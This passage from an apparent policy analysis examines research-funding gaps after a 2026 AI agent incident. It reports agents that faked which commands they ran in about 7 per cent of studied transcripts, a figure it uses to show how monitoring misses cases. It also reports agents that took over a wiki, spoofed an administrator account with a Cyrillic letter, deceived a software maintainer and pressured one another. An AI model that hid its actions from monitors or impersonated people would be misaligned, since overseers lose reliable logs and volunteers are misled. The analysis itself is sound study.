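Investigators found several problems that none of the main proposals singles out for funding, including how separate agents come to cooperate. METR's investigators saw agents risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the attempt, and pressure one another to do the same. The private fund for multi-agent research covers this subject, but its backers set it up in June. The federal bills would let officials shut down or audit a group of agents but would not help anyone understand how such groups form.

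It is also unclear whether investigators can trust the record of what an agent did. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR studied, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought these were small, fairly obvious experiments, but warned that more extensive faking might have been harder to detect. If a company has 1,000 transcripts, 70 of which contain a faked command, and its software catches 90 per cent of those 70, the software will miss seven and the company cannot tell from its output which ones. The Kill Switch Act lets the government act when a system conceals its behaviour, the federal practices rely on monitoring, and auditors need accurate logs. All three depend on a method of detecting concealment that their sponsors do not propose to fund.

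There is also no programme for the people whom agents deceive, such as the software maintainer in AISI's exercise. On the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, one agent created an account that looked like an administrator's by replacing a Latin "e" with the nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Gold Eagle may help organisations repair faulty software, but volunteers also need ways to check whether a stranger asking them to approve a change is a person.

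ARI's request could cover research on faked records and cooperation between agents, if Congress provides the money and an agency chooses those subjects. It would not obviously cover research on why managers ignore or misread warnings. An official inquiry could establish what happened at OpenAI. To learn how often similar problems occur elsewhere and which reporting systems prevent them, researchers would need to compare many companies, as safety researchers have done with airlines and nuclear plants.

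### What one case can prove

A dramatic and unusually well-documented incident does not automatically produce a shared explanation. After July, people who had read the same investigation still disagreed about both the cause and the remedy. Legislators can also cite an incident in support of a bill that may not apply to it, as they did with the Kill Switch Act.

The case cannot show that people's interests determine their explanations. Garimella's article fits that theory well, but people also choose jobs that match their beliefs, so someone who already thinks science needs more money may end up running a university. The employees' petition is probably an example of people arguing against their own interests, which would count against the theory. It would help to know what each advocate proposed before July and whether anyone changed their mind after METR published its findings on 26 August.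 If an advocate's diagnosis stayed the same whatever the investigators found, it probably wasn't based on the incident.

It is too early to say which explanation will attract the most research money. These events cover less than five months, Congress had not settled its spending for fiscal 2027, and the election changed who would control the next budget. The Hugging Face attack is also the incident most likely to prompt proposals, because it was new, involved hundreds of agents and had a well-known victim. A broader study would record which proposals cited each incident disclosed in 2026, including minor ones such as the unpaid fee in Georgia, and what cause they gave. If the same sponsors gave the same cause for very different incidents, their explanations would reflect the sponsors more than the events.
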